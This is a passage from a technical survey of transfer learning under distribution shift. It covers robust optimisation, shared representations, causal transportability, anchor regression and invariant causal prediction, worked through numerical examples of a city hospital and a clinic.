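With C = 1 and γ = 2, the crowd may label an image correctly only 51 per cent of the time when experts label it correctly 60 per cent of the time. The crowd's majority is still right, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many labels as detecting the experts' majority. If the target probability changes smoothly across k features (with a smoothness parameter of 1), n_P source labels are worth about n_P^((2 + k)/(2γ + k)) target labels. For two features, a million crowd labels are worth about 10,000 expert labels at γ = 2 and 1,000 at γ = 3.

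This model assumes that the best diagnosis never changes between source and target. *Adaptive transfer learning* (Reeve, Cannings and Samworth, 2021) allows such changes, which can happen when a hospital tests only some of its patients. Suppose the city records a patient as "at risk" only if a test confirmed it, and only a quarter of at-risk patients get tested. A patient with a 60 per cent chance of being at risk has only a 15 per cent chance of being recorded as such. The city's records still rank patients correctly, but the right threshold is 12.5 per cent instead of 50.

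In general, Reeve and colleagues divide patients into L groups, for instance by income and location. Within each group, the source probability must be within Δ of some function of the target probability. That function must rise around 1/2 with a slope of at least φ, which is 0.25 in the testing example. If few patients have nearly even odds (a margin parameter of 1), the best rate is the smaller of the target-only rate and a sum of three costs:

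- The cost of estimating source probabilities depends on φ²n_P, so a million source records count as 62,500.
- The cost of finding the groups and their thresholds is at most about (L/n_Q)^(2/3). With forty target labels, this is 0.09 for one group and 0.22 for four.
- The cost of an imperfect relationship is (Δ/φ)². For Δ = 0.02 it is about 0.006, and more data from the source do not reduce it.

With ten features spread evenly over their range, smooth probabilities and one group, the error terms add up to about 0.25, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Learning from the forty target labels alone gives about 0.54.

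Other models also assume that the difference between source and target is simpler than the full prediction problem. *A linear adjustment based approach to posterior drift in transfer learning* (2021) assumes that a linear term captures this difference, while *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) assumes that a polynomial approximates it well.

For models with many features, the difference may be small in total size. Suppose only s of p coefficients are non-zero, and the absolute differences between source and target coefficients sum to at most h. With plentiful source data, the squared error in the coefficients is then about

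min{s · log p/n_Q, h · √(log p/n_Q), h²},

a rate that *High-dimensional transfer learning with unaligned ordinal responses* (2026) quotes from earlier work. Let p = 1,000, s = 10 and h = 0.1. With forty target labels the smallest term is h² = 0.01, which the clinic gets by using the city's coefficients unchanged. With 4,000 labels, target-only learning gives 0.017 and the city's coefficients still give 0.01, but using both datasets gives 0.004. The clinic's labels then have to estimate only a small correction. A bound on the modulus alone could not support this improvement.

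### Training for the worst nearby target

A learner can also prepare for a set of possible targets. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over all distributions within distance r of the source. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) defines such sets using the Wasserstein distance. If the target lies within the set, its risk is at most the worst-case risk, and the learner needs no target data.

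Suppose 20 per cent of city patients are over 70, and this share could rise or fall by up to r at the clinic. Model A errs on 5 per cent of younger patients and 20 per cent of older ones, and model B on 10 per cent of both. A's worst-case risk is 0.08 + 0.15r and B's is 0.10, so the robust choice is A for r below about 0.13 and B above it. Choosing B over A lowers the risk from 14 to 10 per cent if 60 per cent of the clinic's patients are over 70, but raises it from 8 to 10 per cent if the clinic has the same age mix as the city.

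Experiments show the same trade-off. When networks in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) reconstructed images of digits from noisy measurements, a small radius worked better at low noise and a large one at high noise. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) tested agents under a large change in their environment. Their average return was 0.037 without robust training, 0.214 with a training radius of 0.1 and 0.254 with 0.2. Most of the gain came from the first increase in radius, though the experiment used only three random seeds.

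The type of distance matters as well as the radius. If the set contains every joint distribution within total variation distance r of the source, the worst case adds r to every classifier's error rate (up to 1), so robust training picks the same classifier as ordinary training. At the coin-toss clinic, where about half of the diagnoses differ from the city's, r must be about 0.5 for the set to include the target. The guaranteed bound on the error rate is then at least about 0.5, which is no better than random guessing.

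The right radius cannot be determined from source data, because they contain no information about how far the target is from the source. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) finds that this method is a better choice than robust satisficing when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing, which sets an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can grow with the shift, may do better when only the direction is known.

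### What the assumption costs

A bound on the modulus is a claim about target risks, so unlabelled data usually cannot verify it. In the example with odd and even protein levels, the modulus for small ε is 1 if the clinic's patients are all ill and 0.01 if they are all healthy, but the learner's data are the same in both cases. Hanneke and Kpotufe define a version of the transfer exponent that depends only on inputs, but they assume that source and target share a best predictor when they use it to draw conclusions about risk. A clinic still has to test the finished predictor on fresh labels to find out how low its risk is.

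The assumption also doesn't help when a shift is large but simple. If the shift reverses every diagnosis, the city's best rule is wrong about every clinic patient and δ(ε) is 1 for every ε, although a single clinic diagnosis would reveal the reversal. If one unknown finding reverses the city's diagnosis, δ(ε) is at least 1/2, so a bound on the modulus gives no useful guarantee from the source. Yet about ten clinic diagnoses are enough if the form of the shift is known.

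Finally, unlimited source data may still leave an error. As ε shrinks to zero, δ(ε) approaches the worst target excess risk among the best source predictors. When the source sample is finite, Hanneke and Kpotufe's lower bound for linear regression gains a term and becomes a constant times

min{dσ²/n_Q, κdσ²/n_P + ε₀},

where κ is now an upper limit on the covariance ratio and ε₀ has the same meaning as before. Take the earlier example of 20 patient types, noise variance 9 and ε₀ = 1, and let κ = 4. With 7,200 source labels, the source side of the formula is 1.1. With a million it is 1.0007, and only target labels can bring the guarantee below 1.

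## Assuming a shared low-dimensional representation

If the city and the clinic share a representation, their rules depend on a patient's record only through the same few features, though they can still disagree about most patients. Source data can then be useful even when the city's best rule fails at the clinic, a case where a bound on the modulus does not help. Hanneke and Kpotufe acknowledge that their moduli do not capture this advantage.

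Suppose a record has 1,000 measurements, but length of stay depends on only ten scores, each a weighted sum of the measurements. One score might reflect inflammation and another kidney function. A high inflammation score could add three days in one hospital and one day in another. The clinic can learn how to compute the scores from other hospitals, then use its few labels to estimate how much each score matters for its own patients. That requires estimating ten numbers instead of 1,000.

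### The linear model and its rate

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analyse this model. There are T source tasks, which could be different hospitals or different outcomes at one hospital. In task t,

y = w_t · (Bᵀx) + noise,

where x contains d measurements and B is a d × k matrix that turns them into k features. All tasks share B, but each has its own k weights, w_t. The target has the same form, with new weights w_Q. Learning takes two steps:

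1. Fit B and all the source weights together, by least squares on the source data.
2. Keep B fixed and fit only w_Q, by least squares on the target labels.

With N source labels in total, n_Q target labels and noise variance σ², the expected target excess risk is at most about

σ² · (kd/N + k/n_Q),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning the features. It contains kd because it takes about that many numbers to specify k directions among d measurements. The second term is the usual regression rate for k unknowns, whereas target-only learning has d unknowns and a rate of σ²d/n_Q.

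*Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) obtains a similar rate, with k² in place of k in the first term. Du and colleagues need more than about d labels in every source task, but this method can find the features with only a few labels per task, too few to learn any one task, provided there are enough tasks. However, it requires the inputs to have the same Gaussian distribution in every task.

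Let d = 1,000, k = 10, σ² = 1 and n_Q = 200. The target term is 10/200 = 0.05. Fifty source tasks with 20,000 labels each give N = 1,000,000, so the source term is 0.01 and the total is 0.06.

Target-only learning would need about 20,000 labels to reach an excess risk of 0.05. With only 200 labels for 1,000 coefficients, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit every label exactly. Suppose the measurements are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the squared coefficients sum to 1. Predicting the average stay for everyone then has an excess risk of 1. If the coefficient vector is equally likely to point in any direction, no target-only learner can have an average excess risk below 0.80, even without noise, because 200 patients span only a fifth of the 1,000 dimensions.

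### What the source tasks must cover

The two-term rate requires the source weights to spread over all k directions. A single regression task reveals only the direction of its own weights, however many labels it has. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) states that covering every possible target takes at least k source tasks. Having enough tasks does not guarantee this coverage, since fifty hospitals with identical weights reveal only one direction. But one data set with many classes can replace many tasks, as Du and colleagues note, because each class has its own weights.

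The source inputs must also vary in every direction that the target inputs do. If the source variance in some direction is a tenth of the target variance, the source term in the bound becomes ten times as large. *Multi-Task Learning of Conditional Mean Operators* (2026) makes a similar point about nonlinear features, which the data do not constrain where there are no training inputs. For example, if no source hospital treats children, features that work for adults could behave in any way on children.

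Finally, the target rule must depend only on the k shared features. The rate above is an average over targets whose weights favour no particular direction. For a single fixed target, Du and colleagues' bound becomes

σ² · (k²d/N + k²/n_P + k/n_Q),

where n_P is the number of labels per source task. In the example this is 0.155 instead of 0.06.

The seemingly simpler assumption that source and target tasks are random draws from one population of tasks gives a weaker guarantee. Du and colleagues cite an example in which, under this assumption alone, the error with T source tasks stays at order 1/T even with unlimited labels per task, because the tasks drawn can miss something needed for the target.

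### A direction that no source task uses

Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that if the source tasks use only k − 1 of the features, their data contain no information about the last one. Suppose all fifty source tasks use the same nine features, but length of stay at the clinic also depends on a tenth, a pattern across many measurements that marks long exposure to a pesticide. If this pattern accounts for a quarter of the sum of squared coefficients, a predictor that uses the other nine features perfectly still has an excess risk of 0.25.

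The missing feature also acts as extra noise while the clinic fits the other nine weights, which raises the target term to 1.25 · 9/200 = 0.056. With 200 target labels, and ignoring constants, the excess risk is:

| Source labels in total | Sources use all ten features | Sources miss one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1 million | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 10 million | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.31 |

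A better method could not help much. The missing direction could be anywhere in the 991 dimensions that the nine known features do not span, and only the clinic's labels contain information about it, so finding it is target-only learning on a slightly smaller problem. Even if the clinic knew the other nine weights exactly and its labels had no noise, the excess risk averaged over possible directions would be at least 0.20.

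More target labels help only if the clinic stops relying on the nine fixed features. Beyond about 4,000 labels, target-only learning has lower excess risk, so keeping those features causes negative transfer.

Less extreme cases lie between the two columns. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, define task diversity for general features and losses. Take any wrong representation, refit the last step for each task, and measure how much risk the mistake adds. The source tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every wrong representation,

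added risk on the worst new task ≤ (average added risk on the source tasks)/ν + ε.

In the pesticide example, a wrong tenth feature adds nothing to the error on the source tasks but 0.25 at the clinic, so ε must be at least 0.25. If one of the fifty source tasks used the tenth feature as much as the clinic does, the mistake would add 0.25 on that task, or 0.005 averaged over all fifty, so ν would be at most 1/50. More source data would then reduce the error, but the same guarantee could require fifty times as much.

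The target's features may also differ slightly from the shared ones. *Robust and Adaptive Spectral Method for Representation Multi-Task Learning with Contamination* (2025) allows a bounded distance between them. In the linear model, features that are off by an angle with sine h add at most about h² to the excess risk, so h = 0.1 adds at most about 0.01.

### Refitting the last layer

A deep neural network has the same two-part structure, in which the last layer usually takes weighted sums of features computed by the earlier layers. Refitting only the last layer of a pretrained network is therefore the second step of the procedure above. Tripuraneni and colleagues regard the success of this practice with networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as a leading example of transfer through shared features.

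For nonlinear features, Du and colleagues replace kd in the source term with a measure of the complexity of the feature class, while the target term remains k/n_Q. A network with many parameters can therefore need a very large amount of pretraining data without needing more target labels. Many networks produce hundreds of features, often more than there are target labels. For this case, Du and colleagues give a bound that relies on penalizing large weights instead of on a small k. It helps if the source tasks rely mainly on a few combinations of the features.

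This does not contradict the impossibility result, which covers every pair (P, Q), including those with no useful shared features. Pretraining would not help at the coin-toss clinic. If someone chooses ten features of its records without seeing its labels, then with probability above 99.9 per cent, even the best linear rule on those features errs on more than 30 per cent of patients. Few-label learning works on photographs because the shapes and textures that distinguish one set of objects also help to distinguish others.

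The theorems only partly explain this success. They assume labelled source tasks, but many current image networks learn their features from unlabelled images. Nobody has shown that such pretraining covers every direction a new task might need.

Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the target labels must fit more than k numbers. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a procedure akin to fine-tuning can match the result of learning from the better of the two data sets alone when source and target share a best predictor, but risks negative transfer otherwise. Tasks that share only features generally have different best predictors, so this risk applies to them.

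*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares these approaches on text classification with 16 training labels per class. On the 11 development data sets, full fine-tuning averaged 84.7 per cent and LoRA, which trains only small corrections to the network's weights, averaged 86.2. Both varied widely between random seeds. Simple classifiers on a frozen network averaged 90.0 per cent, and prompt-based fine-tuning, which turns each task into filling in a missing word, reached 90.5. Changing the features is therefore not always harmful. Full fine-tuning and LoRA may do worse partly because they train a new output layer from scratch.

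### Experiments with few labels

Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, tested frozen image networks on 11 data sets, including pets, aircraft and satellite images. They fitted a linear classifier to the features of DINOv3, a network pretrained on unlabelled images, and reported earlier results for CLIP, an older network of similar size. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

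| Labelled images per class | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 features | 62.0 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 |
| CLIP features | 45.8 | 58.0 | 68.0 | 74.5 | 78.8 |

Eight labels per class with the newer features gave better results than 16 with the older ones. Feature quality mattered more than the adaptation method. When Bensaid and colleagues gave earlier adaptation methods the same features, none did materially better than a well-regularized linear classifier.

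The class names also supplied information. In networks that learn from images and text together, a name was about as useful as four to eight labelled images. The best such network reached 83.8 per cent from the names alone and 87.1 per cent with one image per class, so the label can contribute very little to an accuracy reported "from one label".

Benchmarks can also make transfer look easier than it is, because they often pretrain and test on different classes from the same collection. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) measured this effect on eight image data sets with three network designs and one to ten labels per class. Pretraining on other classes from the target's collection raised accuracy by 33.4 percentage points on average, compared with 23.8 points for pretraining on a different collection.

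The choice of source mattered even more. On handwritten characters, with 20 classes and five labels per class, accuracy ranged from 45.5 to 72.6 per cent depending on which other collection supplied the features. Pretraining on characters from the same collection gave 61.7 per cent, less than the best of these, so a source that looks like the target does not always supply the most useful features.

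Medical images are a clear example of missing features. In *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) froze DINOv3 and trained small classifiers on its features. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Across 14 conditions on chest X-rays, the largest DINOv3 model they tested had an average AUC of 0.787, slightly above the 0.777 of a network pretrained on medical images. For pneumonia, DINOv3 had the lower AUC, 0.871 compared with 0.883.

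The same approach did much worse at detecting tumours on microscope slides of lymph nodes, with 270 slides for training and 129 for testing. Two DINOv3 models had AUCs of 0.840 and 0.805, no better than an older network's 0.842, while UNI, a network pretrained on pathology slides, reached 0.965. The training slides and the type of classifier were the same, so the labels were enough for high accuracy with suitable features. Liu and colleagues conclude that features from natural images do not capture the fine texture that pathologists rely on. They found even larger failures on electron microscopy and on PET scans, where DINOv3's features followed the anatomy instead of the metabolic activity that reveals a tumour.

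### Checking the assumption

A developer can check part of the diversity condition by estimating the source weights and looking for directions they barely use. Neither source data nor unlabelled target data can reveal a feature that only the target needs. A few fresh target labels can show that a refitted model has high risk, but they cannot easily show why, because with so few labels a missing feature is hard to distinguish from noise.

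The clinic can also use fresh labels to compare several pretrained networks, as with any short list of finished models. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues tried to choose the source before pretraining, using measures such as image contrast and the overlap between source and target features. Their choice was close to the best source, with a median loss of 1.37 percentage points. But they had calibrated the measures on pairs of collections where they already knew how well transfer worked, so the method relies on new targets behaving like earlier ones.

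## Assuming known causal structure

With a shared representation, the clinic still has to learn some weights from its own labels. It may need no labels if someone knows which processes, or mechanisms, generate the data and which of them differ between the city and the clinic. Under this kind of assumption, a shift can change some mechanisms by any amount, as long as the others stay exactly the same.

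### Structural causal models

A structural causal model has one equation for each variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and random noise. Suppose the clinic wants to estimate the severity of a lung disease without an expensive scan. It records each patient's smoking history, dust exposure and results on two blood tests, all on numerical scales. One possible model is

smoking = noise

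dust = noise

severity = smoking + dust + noise

test A = severity + noise

test B = severity + noise,

with independent noise in each equation.

These equations work in only one direction, unlike ordinary algebraic equations. More dust makes the disease more severe, which raises both test results, but a faulty machine that raises a test result does not affect the disease. A causal graph shows this direction with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here, arrows run from smoking and dust to severity, and from severity to each test.

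A missing arrow in the causal graph is also an assumption. Leaving dust out of the equation for test A assumes that, among patients with equally severe disease, dust exposure makes no difference to the result. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat every such omission as an empirical claim.

### Marking what may change

To compare two populations, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a selection diagram, which adds a node S to the causal graph with an arrow to every variable whose equation or noise may differ between the populations. If the clinic's patients have smoked more and worked in dustier places, and its laboratory reads test A too high, S points to smoking, dust and test A. S has no arrow to severity, which means that the same smoking and dust lead to the same distribution of severity in both populations.

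*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) models covariate shift as a case where the inputs cause the label and only the inputs' mechanism changes. In label shift, the label causes the inputs and S points only to the label. In the causal version of arbitrary shift, S points to every variable. No mechanism then has to be the same in both populations, and Pearl and Bareinboim note that no information can pass between the populations.

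A quantity is transportable if the diagram and the available data determine its value in the target. Pearl and Bareinboim developed this idea for treatment effects, and one of their examples shows why data alone are not enough. A trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect, and researchers want to know the average effect in New York, where language skills differ. Language skills do not affect the outcome, but age, which nobody recorded, affects both language skills and the outcome. The Los Angeles average applies unchanged if New Yorkers are the same age and simply acquire their skills earlier, but it may not if they are older. The researchers cannot tell from the recorded data which explanation is right, so they need to know why the populations differ.

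### Which features separate the label from the shift

Once we have a selection diagram, a graphical rule called d-separation identifies features that are safe to use. It considers every path between S and the label, following arrows in either direction. A variable on the path is a collider if both neighbouring arrows point into it. A set of features blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

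- The set contains a variable on the path that is not a collider.
- The path has a collider, and the set contains neither the collider nor anything that the collider directly or indirectly causes.

If the set of features blocks every path between S and the label, it d-separates them. The set is then invariant, meaning that the label has the same distribution given those features in source and target.

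There are three paths from S to severity in the example:

- S → smoking → severity, which a set blocks by including smoking.
- S → dust → severity, which a set blocks by including dust.
- S → test A ← severity, which a set blocks by leaving out test A.

Including test A, a collider, makes the relation between features and label depend on the laboratory. Before we see the result, knowing which laboratory processed the test adds no information about severity beyond what smoking and dust provide. But if the laboratory's readings are 3 points too high, a result of 10 indicates less severe disease than it would elsewhere.

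Two sets pass the test: smoking and dust alone, or smoking and dust with test B.

### The risks in a worked example

Kostin and colleagues use a model with exactly this structure to compare the choices. Write X₁ and X₂ for the causes, Y for severity, and X₃ and X₄ for tests A and B. Each equation has noise U with mean 0 and variance 1. In the city,

X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₂, Y = X₁ + X₂ + U_Y, X₃ = Y + U₃, X₄ = Y + U₄.

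At the clinic, the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each have an extra term, t. We fit linear predictors to unlimited city data and calculate their mean squared errors at the clinic.

The best predictor that uses only the causes is X₁ + X₂. Its error is U_Y, which has variance 1. The equation for Y is the same at the clinic, so the target risk is 1 for every t.

Adding test B gives some information about U_Y, because

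X₄ − X₁ − X₂ = U_Y + U₄.

The two noise terms have the same variance, so the best estimate of U_Y is half of this sum. The predictor becomes

X₁ + X₂ + ½(X₄ − X₁ − X₂) = ½(X₁ + X₂ + X₄),

and its error is U_Y − ½(U_Y + U₄) = ½(U_Y − U₄). The target risk is therefore ¼(1 + 1) = 1/2, again for every t.

With all four features, the city data supply two noisy measurements of U_Y, namely U_Y + U₃ and U_Y + U₄. By symmetry they get the same weight, a. The error is

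(1 − 2a)U_Y − aU₃ − aU₄,

with mean square (1 − 2a)² + 2a². This is smallest at a = 1/3, which gives the predictor ⅓(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) and a source risk of 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3.

At the clinic, X₃ − X₁ − X₂ equals U_Y + U₃ + t. The predictor gives this measurement a weight of 1/3, so every prediction is t/3 too high. The error is now ⅓(U_Y − U₃ − U₄) − t/3, and because the noise has mean zero, the target risk is

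1/3 + t²/9.

| Shift t | Causes alone | Causes and test B | All four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 1.22 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.45 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.11 |

Using all four features gives the lowest risk until 1/3 + t²/9 = 1/2, which happens at t = √(3/2) ≈ 1.22. Beyond that, using the causes with test B gives lower risk. Once t exceeds √6 ≈ 2.45, even the causes alone give lower risk than the full set, whose risk grows without limit as t increases.

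The extra smoking and dust at the clinic do not affect these three risks, because they change severity and both tests as the city's equations predict. They do affect the risk of a predictor that leaves out a cause. For example, a predictor based on smoking alone has error X₂ + U_Y and target risk 2 + t².

The best linear predictor for the clinic subtracts t/3 from the full model's prediction and has a risk of 1/3 at every t. Predicting from the causes and test B therefore has an excess risk of 1/6, which more city data cannot remove. In this example, the clinic could estimate t from records without diagnoses, because the two tests have equal averages in the city and differ by t on average at the clinic. But this correction requires knowing that the shift only adds a constant to test A. The invariant predictors don't depend on how test A shifts, so their risks would stay the same even if test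 A became pure noise.

### The best invariant set

In *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019) show which features to keep in general. They discard every effect of the label that the shift changes directly, along with everything those effects cause. They then keep the smallest subset of the remaining features that contains all the information those features carry about the label. This subset, which they call the stable blanket, consists of the label's direct causes, its remaining direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. These other causes can make the effects more informative. For example, if a drug lowers fever, knowing whether a patient takes it makes their temperature a better sign of illness.

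Pfister and colleagues prove that, among feature sets whose relation to the label stays the same across all permitted shifts, the stable blanket gives the regression with the lowest mean squared error. If nothing shifts, the stable blanket contains every feature that adds information about the label. If every variable except the label may shift, it contains only the label's direct causes. In the lung example, the stable blanket consists of smoking, dust and test B.

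The theorem assumes that the label's equation does not change and that no hidden variables link the label to the features. It also assumes that the causal graph is known, although Kostin and colleagues point out that people rarely know it in full. Researchers can sometimes learn parts of it from several sources.

### A stable risk can still be high

Under invariance, the chosen features have the same relation to the label in both places, but they may predict it poorly. If smoking and dust explained almost none of the variation in severity, a predictor based on them would be almost useless in both places. Even the empty set of features can be invariant, and a predictor based on it gives every patient the same prediction.

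Insisting on exact invariance can also exclude a very good predictor. Jalaldoust and colleagues construct an example with ten yes-or-no causes that determine the label, except that a hidden factor reverses it in 20 per cent of cases. A marker reveals the hidden factor almost perfectly in two sources but is random in the target. Another feature usually copies the label, but one time in ten it copies the marker instead. The error rates are:

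| Features used | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and marker | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| Causes alone | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The feature that usually copies the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The last feature fails the d-separation test because the changed marker affects it. But predicting from this feature gives far fewer errors in the target than predicting from the causes, because the marker affects it in only a tenth of cases.

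When the diagram and source data do not determine a model's target risk, Jalaldoust and colleagues calculate the highest target risk consistent with both. If this upper bound is low enough, a developer can use the model without target labels. They also search for the predictor with the lowest bound. Their guarantee, too, depends on the diagram being correct.

### When the label's own mechanism changes

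If S points directly to the label, no feature lies between them, so no set of features can block the path. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) therefore concludes that no stable feature set exists in this case. The coin-toss clinic is an extreme example because it replaces the city's rule for producing diagnoses with coin tosses.

Using only the causes can then be the worst choice. Suppose the clinic's laboratory reads both tests correctly, but an unrecorded infection makes every patient 3 points sicker than smoking and dust would predict. The causes contain no trace of the infection, whereas the tests reflect it. Now compare this with a clinic that has no infection but whose laboratory reads both tests 3 points too high. The same calculations as before give these target risks:

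| Features used | Both tests read 3 points too high | Patients are 3 points sicker |
|---|---|---|
| Causes alone | 1 | 10 |
| Causes and test B | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| All four features | 4.33 | 1.33 |

All four features have the same joint distribution in both cases, so we cannot tell from city data and undiagnosed clinic records whether to trust the causes or the tests. A few scans would be enough to tell, because average severity at any given level of smoking and dust differs by 3 points between the two cases.

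The table also shows that a feature set that is invariant for one target may not be for another. The causes and test B together were safe when only test A's calibration changed, but now their risk is 2.75. The city's data are the same in both cases. Kostin and colleagues point out that, in general, no amount of source data can establish that a feature set is invariant to the target. Someone has to know, for instance, that the clinic calibrates test B the same way the city does.

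Knowledge of the causal structure may be hard to get in medicine. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 82 studies and concluded that it remains unclear when researchers can reliably identify invariant mechanisms across clinical sites. Imaging protocols, labelling practices and disease patterns may change together. The review also warns that forcing a model to ignore differences between populations can remove information that matters for diagnosis.

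### Hidden causes

A hidden common cause can leave no useful set of features even if the label's mechanism stays the same. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that predicts lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which is missing from the data, causes cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Hospitals differ only in their policy for prescribing aspirin.

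The relevant path is

cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← S.

Aspirin is a collider on this path, so including it opens the path. Including chest pain also opens the path, because chest pain depends on aspirin. Only the empty set is invariant, so the model has to give every patient the same probability of cancer.

Subbaswamy and colleagues recover some of the lost information with a method they call graph surgery. It removes the prescribing mechanism from the model and calculates

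probability of cancer × probability of this patient's pain, given cancer status and aspirin use,

for cancer and for no cancer, then rescales the two results to sum to 1. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have cancer. Among aspirin users, 50 per cent of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10 per cent of the others. An aspirin user with chest pain then gets a predicted probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.09), or about 36 per cent. This number takes account of aspirin's effect on pain but ignores what a prescription suggests about smoking, so it does not depend on the prescribing policy. The method needs a correct graph, and hidden variables sometimes make the required quantities impossible to calculate from source data.

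Hidden causes can also leave too many invariant sets. If there are no hidden causes, the full graph and the list of changed mechanisms lead to a single best set. Kostin and colleagues cite a result from *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2024) that, with hidden causes, d features can have as many as 2^(d/4) invariant sets that would lose d-separation if any other feature were added. For 40 features, that is 1,024 candidates.

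### Anchor regression for limited shifts

Protecting against shifts of any size makes predictions less accurate when the actual shift is small. In the four-feature example, using all the features is better up to t = 1.22. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) argue that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large and propose a compromise for linear models.

The method needs a variable, called the anchor, that nothing else in the model influences and that accounts for some of the variation in the source data. It could record which of several source hospitals treated each patient. A prediction's residual is the true label minus the predicted one. Anchor regression splits each residual into the average for that patient's hospital and the patient's deviation from that average, then chooses the coefficients b that minimize

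mean of (deviation from hospital average)² + γ · mean of (hospital average)².

If the anchor is numerical, the method replaces the hospital average with a linear prediction of the residual from the anchor. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is least squares. A larger γ penalizes predictors that are systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

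Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for any coefficients b, this objective equals the highest risk over a set of shifts in the directions in which the anchor moves the source data. In the simplest case, with one such direction, the squared size of a shift can be up to γ times the anchor's mean squared effect in the sources. The penalty therefore determines how large a shift the predictor is designed to handle.

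In one of their examples, a hidden variable affects both the feature and the label. Suppose the feature X is a patient's delay before treatment and the label Y is the length of stay, both measured from their averages. Frailty, H, which nobody records, increases both:

X = A + H + noise, Y = X + 2H + noise.

The anchor A is 1 in one source hospital and −1 in the other, and H and the noise terms each have variance 1. The causal effect of delay on length of stay is 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of 5/3 because a long delay is also a sign of frailty. Anchor regression gives a coefficient of (γ + 4)/(γ + 2), which falls from 5/3 at γ = 1 towards 1 as γ grows. At γ = 5 it is about 1.29.

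If the average delay at the clinic is t, a predictor with coefficient b has target risk

(1 − b)²(t² + 1) + (3 − b)² + 1.

| Average delay t at the clinic | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts of up to √5, or about 2.24, in either direction. It beats both alternatives for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5.

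The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. The source hospitals in this example differ only in delay, so the guarantee does not cover a clinic whose patients are frailer. If average frailty there is 2 units higher, the causal coefficient has a risk of 21 and least squares about 10, because delay is now useful as a sign of frailty. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise found an example in which the causal effect did worse than least squares for every size of shift in the hidden variable. If the anchor also affects frailty or the label in the source data, the guarantee also covers shifts in those directions, although the causal effect may then be impossible to identify.

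γ, like the radius in distributionally robust optimisation, must come from outside knowledge. Subbaswamy and colleagues object that methods for limited shifts guarantee nothing beyond the shift size chosen during training, and they prefer protection against shifts of any size where failures are dangerous. In the delay example, that means accepting a risk of 5 at every t, whereas the limited method keeps the risk at 4.4 or less for shifts of up to 2.24.

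## Learning what is invariant from several sources

Choosing invariant features from a causal graph requires knowing the graph and which mechanisms change. If several hospitals supply labelled data, a learner can instead look for features that have the same relation to the label in all of them. Researchers call each source an environment. The clinic has to assume that a relation found in every source also holds for its own patients.

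### Testing every feature set

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure. They assume that for some set of features S*, the label is a weighted sum of those features plus independent noise, with the same weights and noise distribution in every environment. The direct causes of the label form such a set if the label's own equation never changes and no hidden variable affects both the label and its causes. The procedure, called invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

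1. For every set of features, including the empty set, test whether a linear regression of the label on those features has the same weights and the same residual variance in every environment.
2. Discard the sets that fail the test at significance level α.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining set.

Suppose dust exposure makes a lung disease more severe and severity raises the result of a blood test:

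severity = dust + noise, test = severity + noise.

Each noise term has variance 1. Dust exposure has variance 1 in hospital 1 and variance 4 in hospital 2, and nothing else differs. With unlimited data, the regressions are:

| Features | Weights, hospital 1 | Weights, hospital 2 | Residual variance, hospitals 1 and 2 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | No |
| Dust | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
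| Test | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
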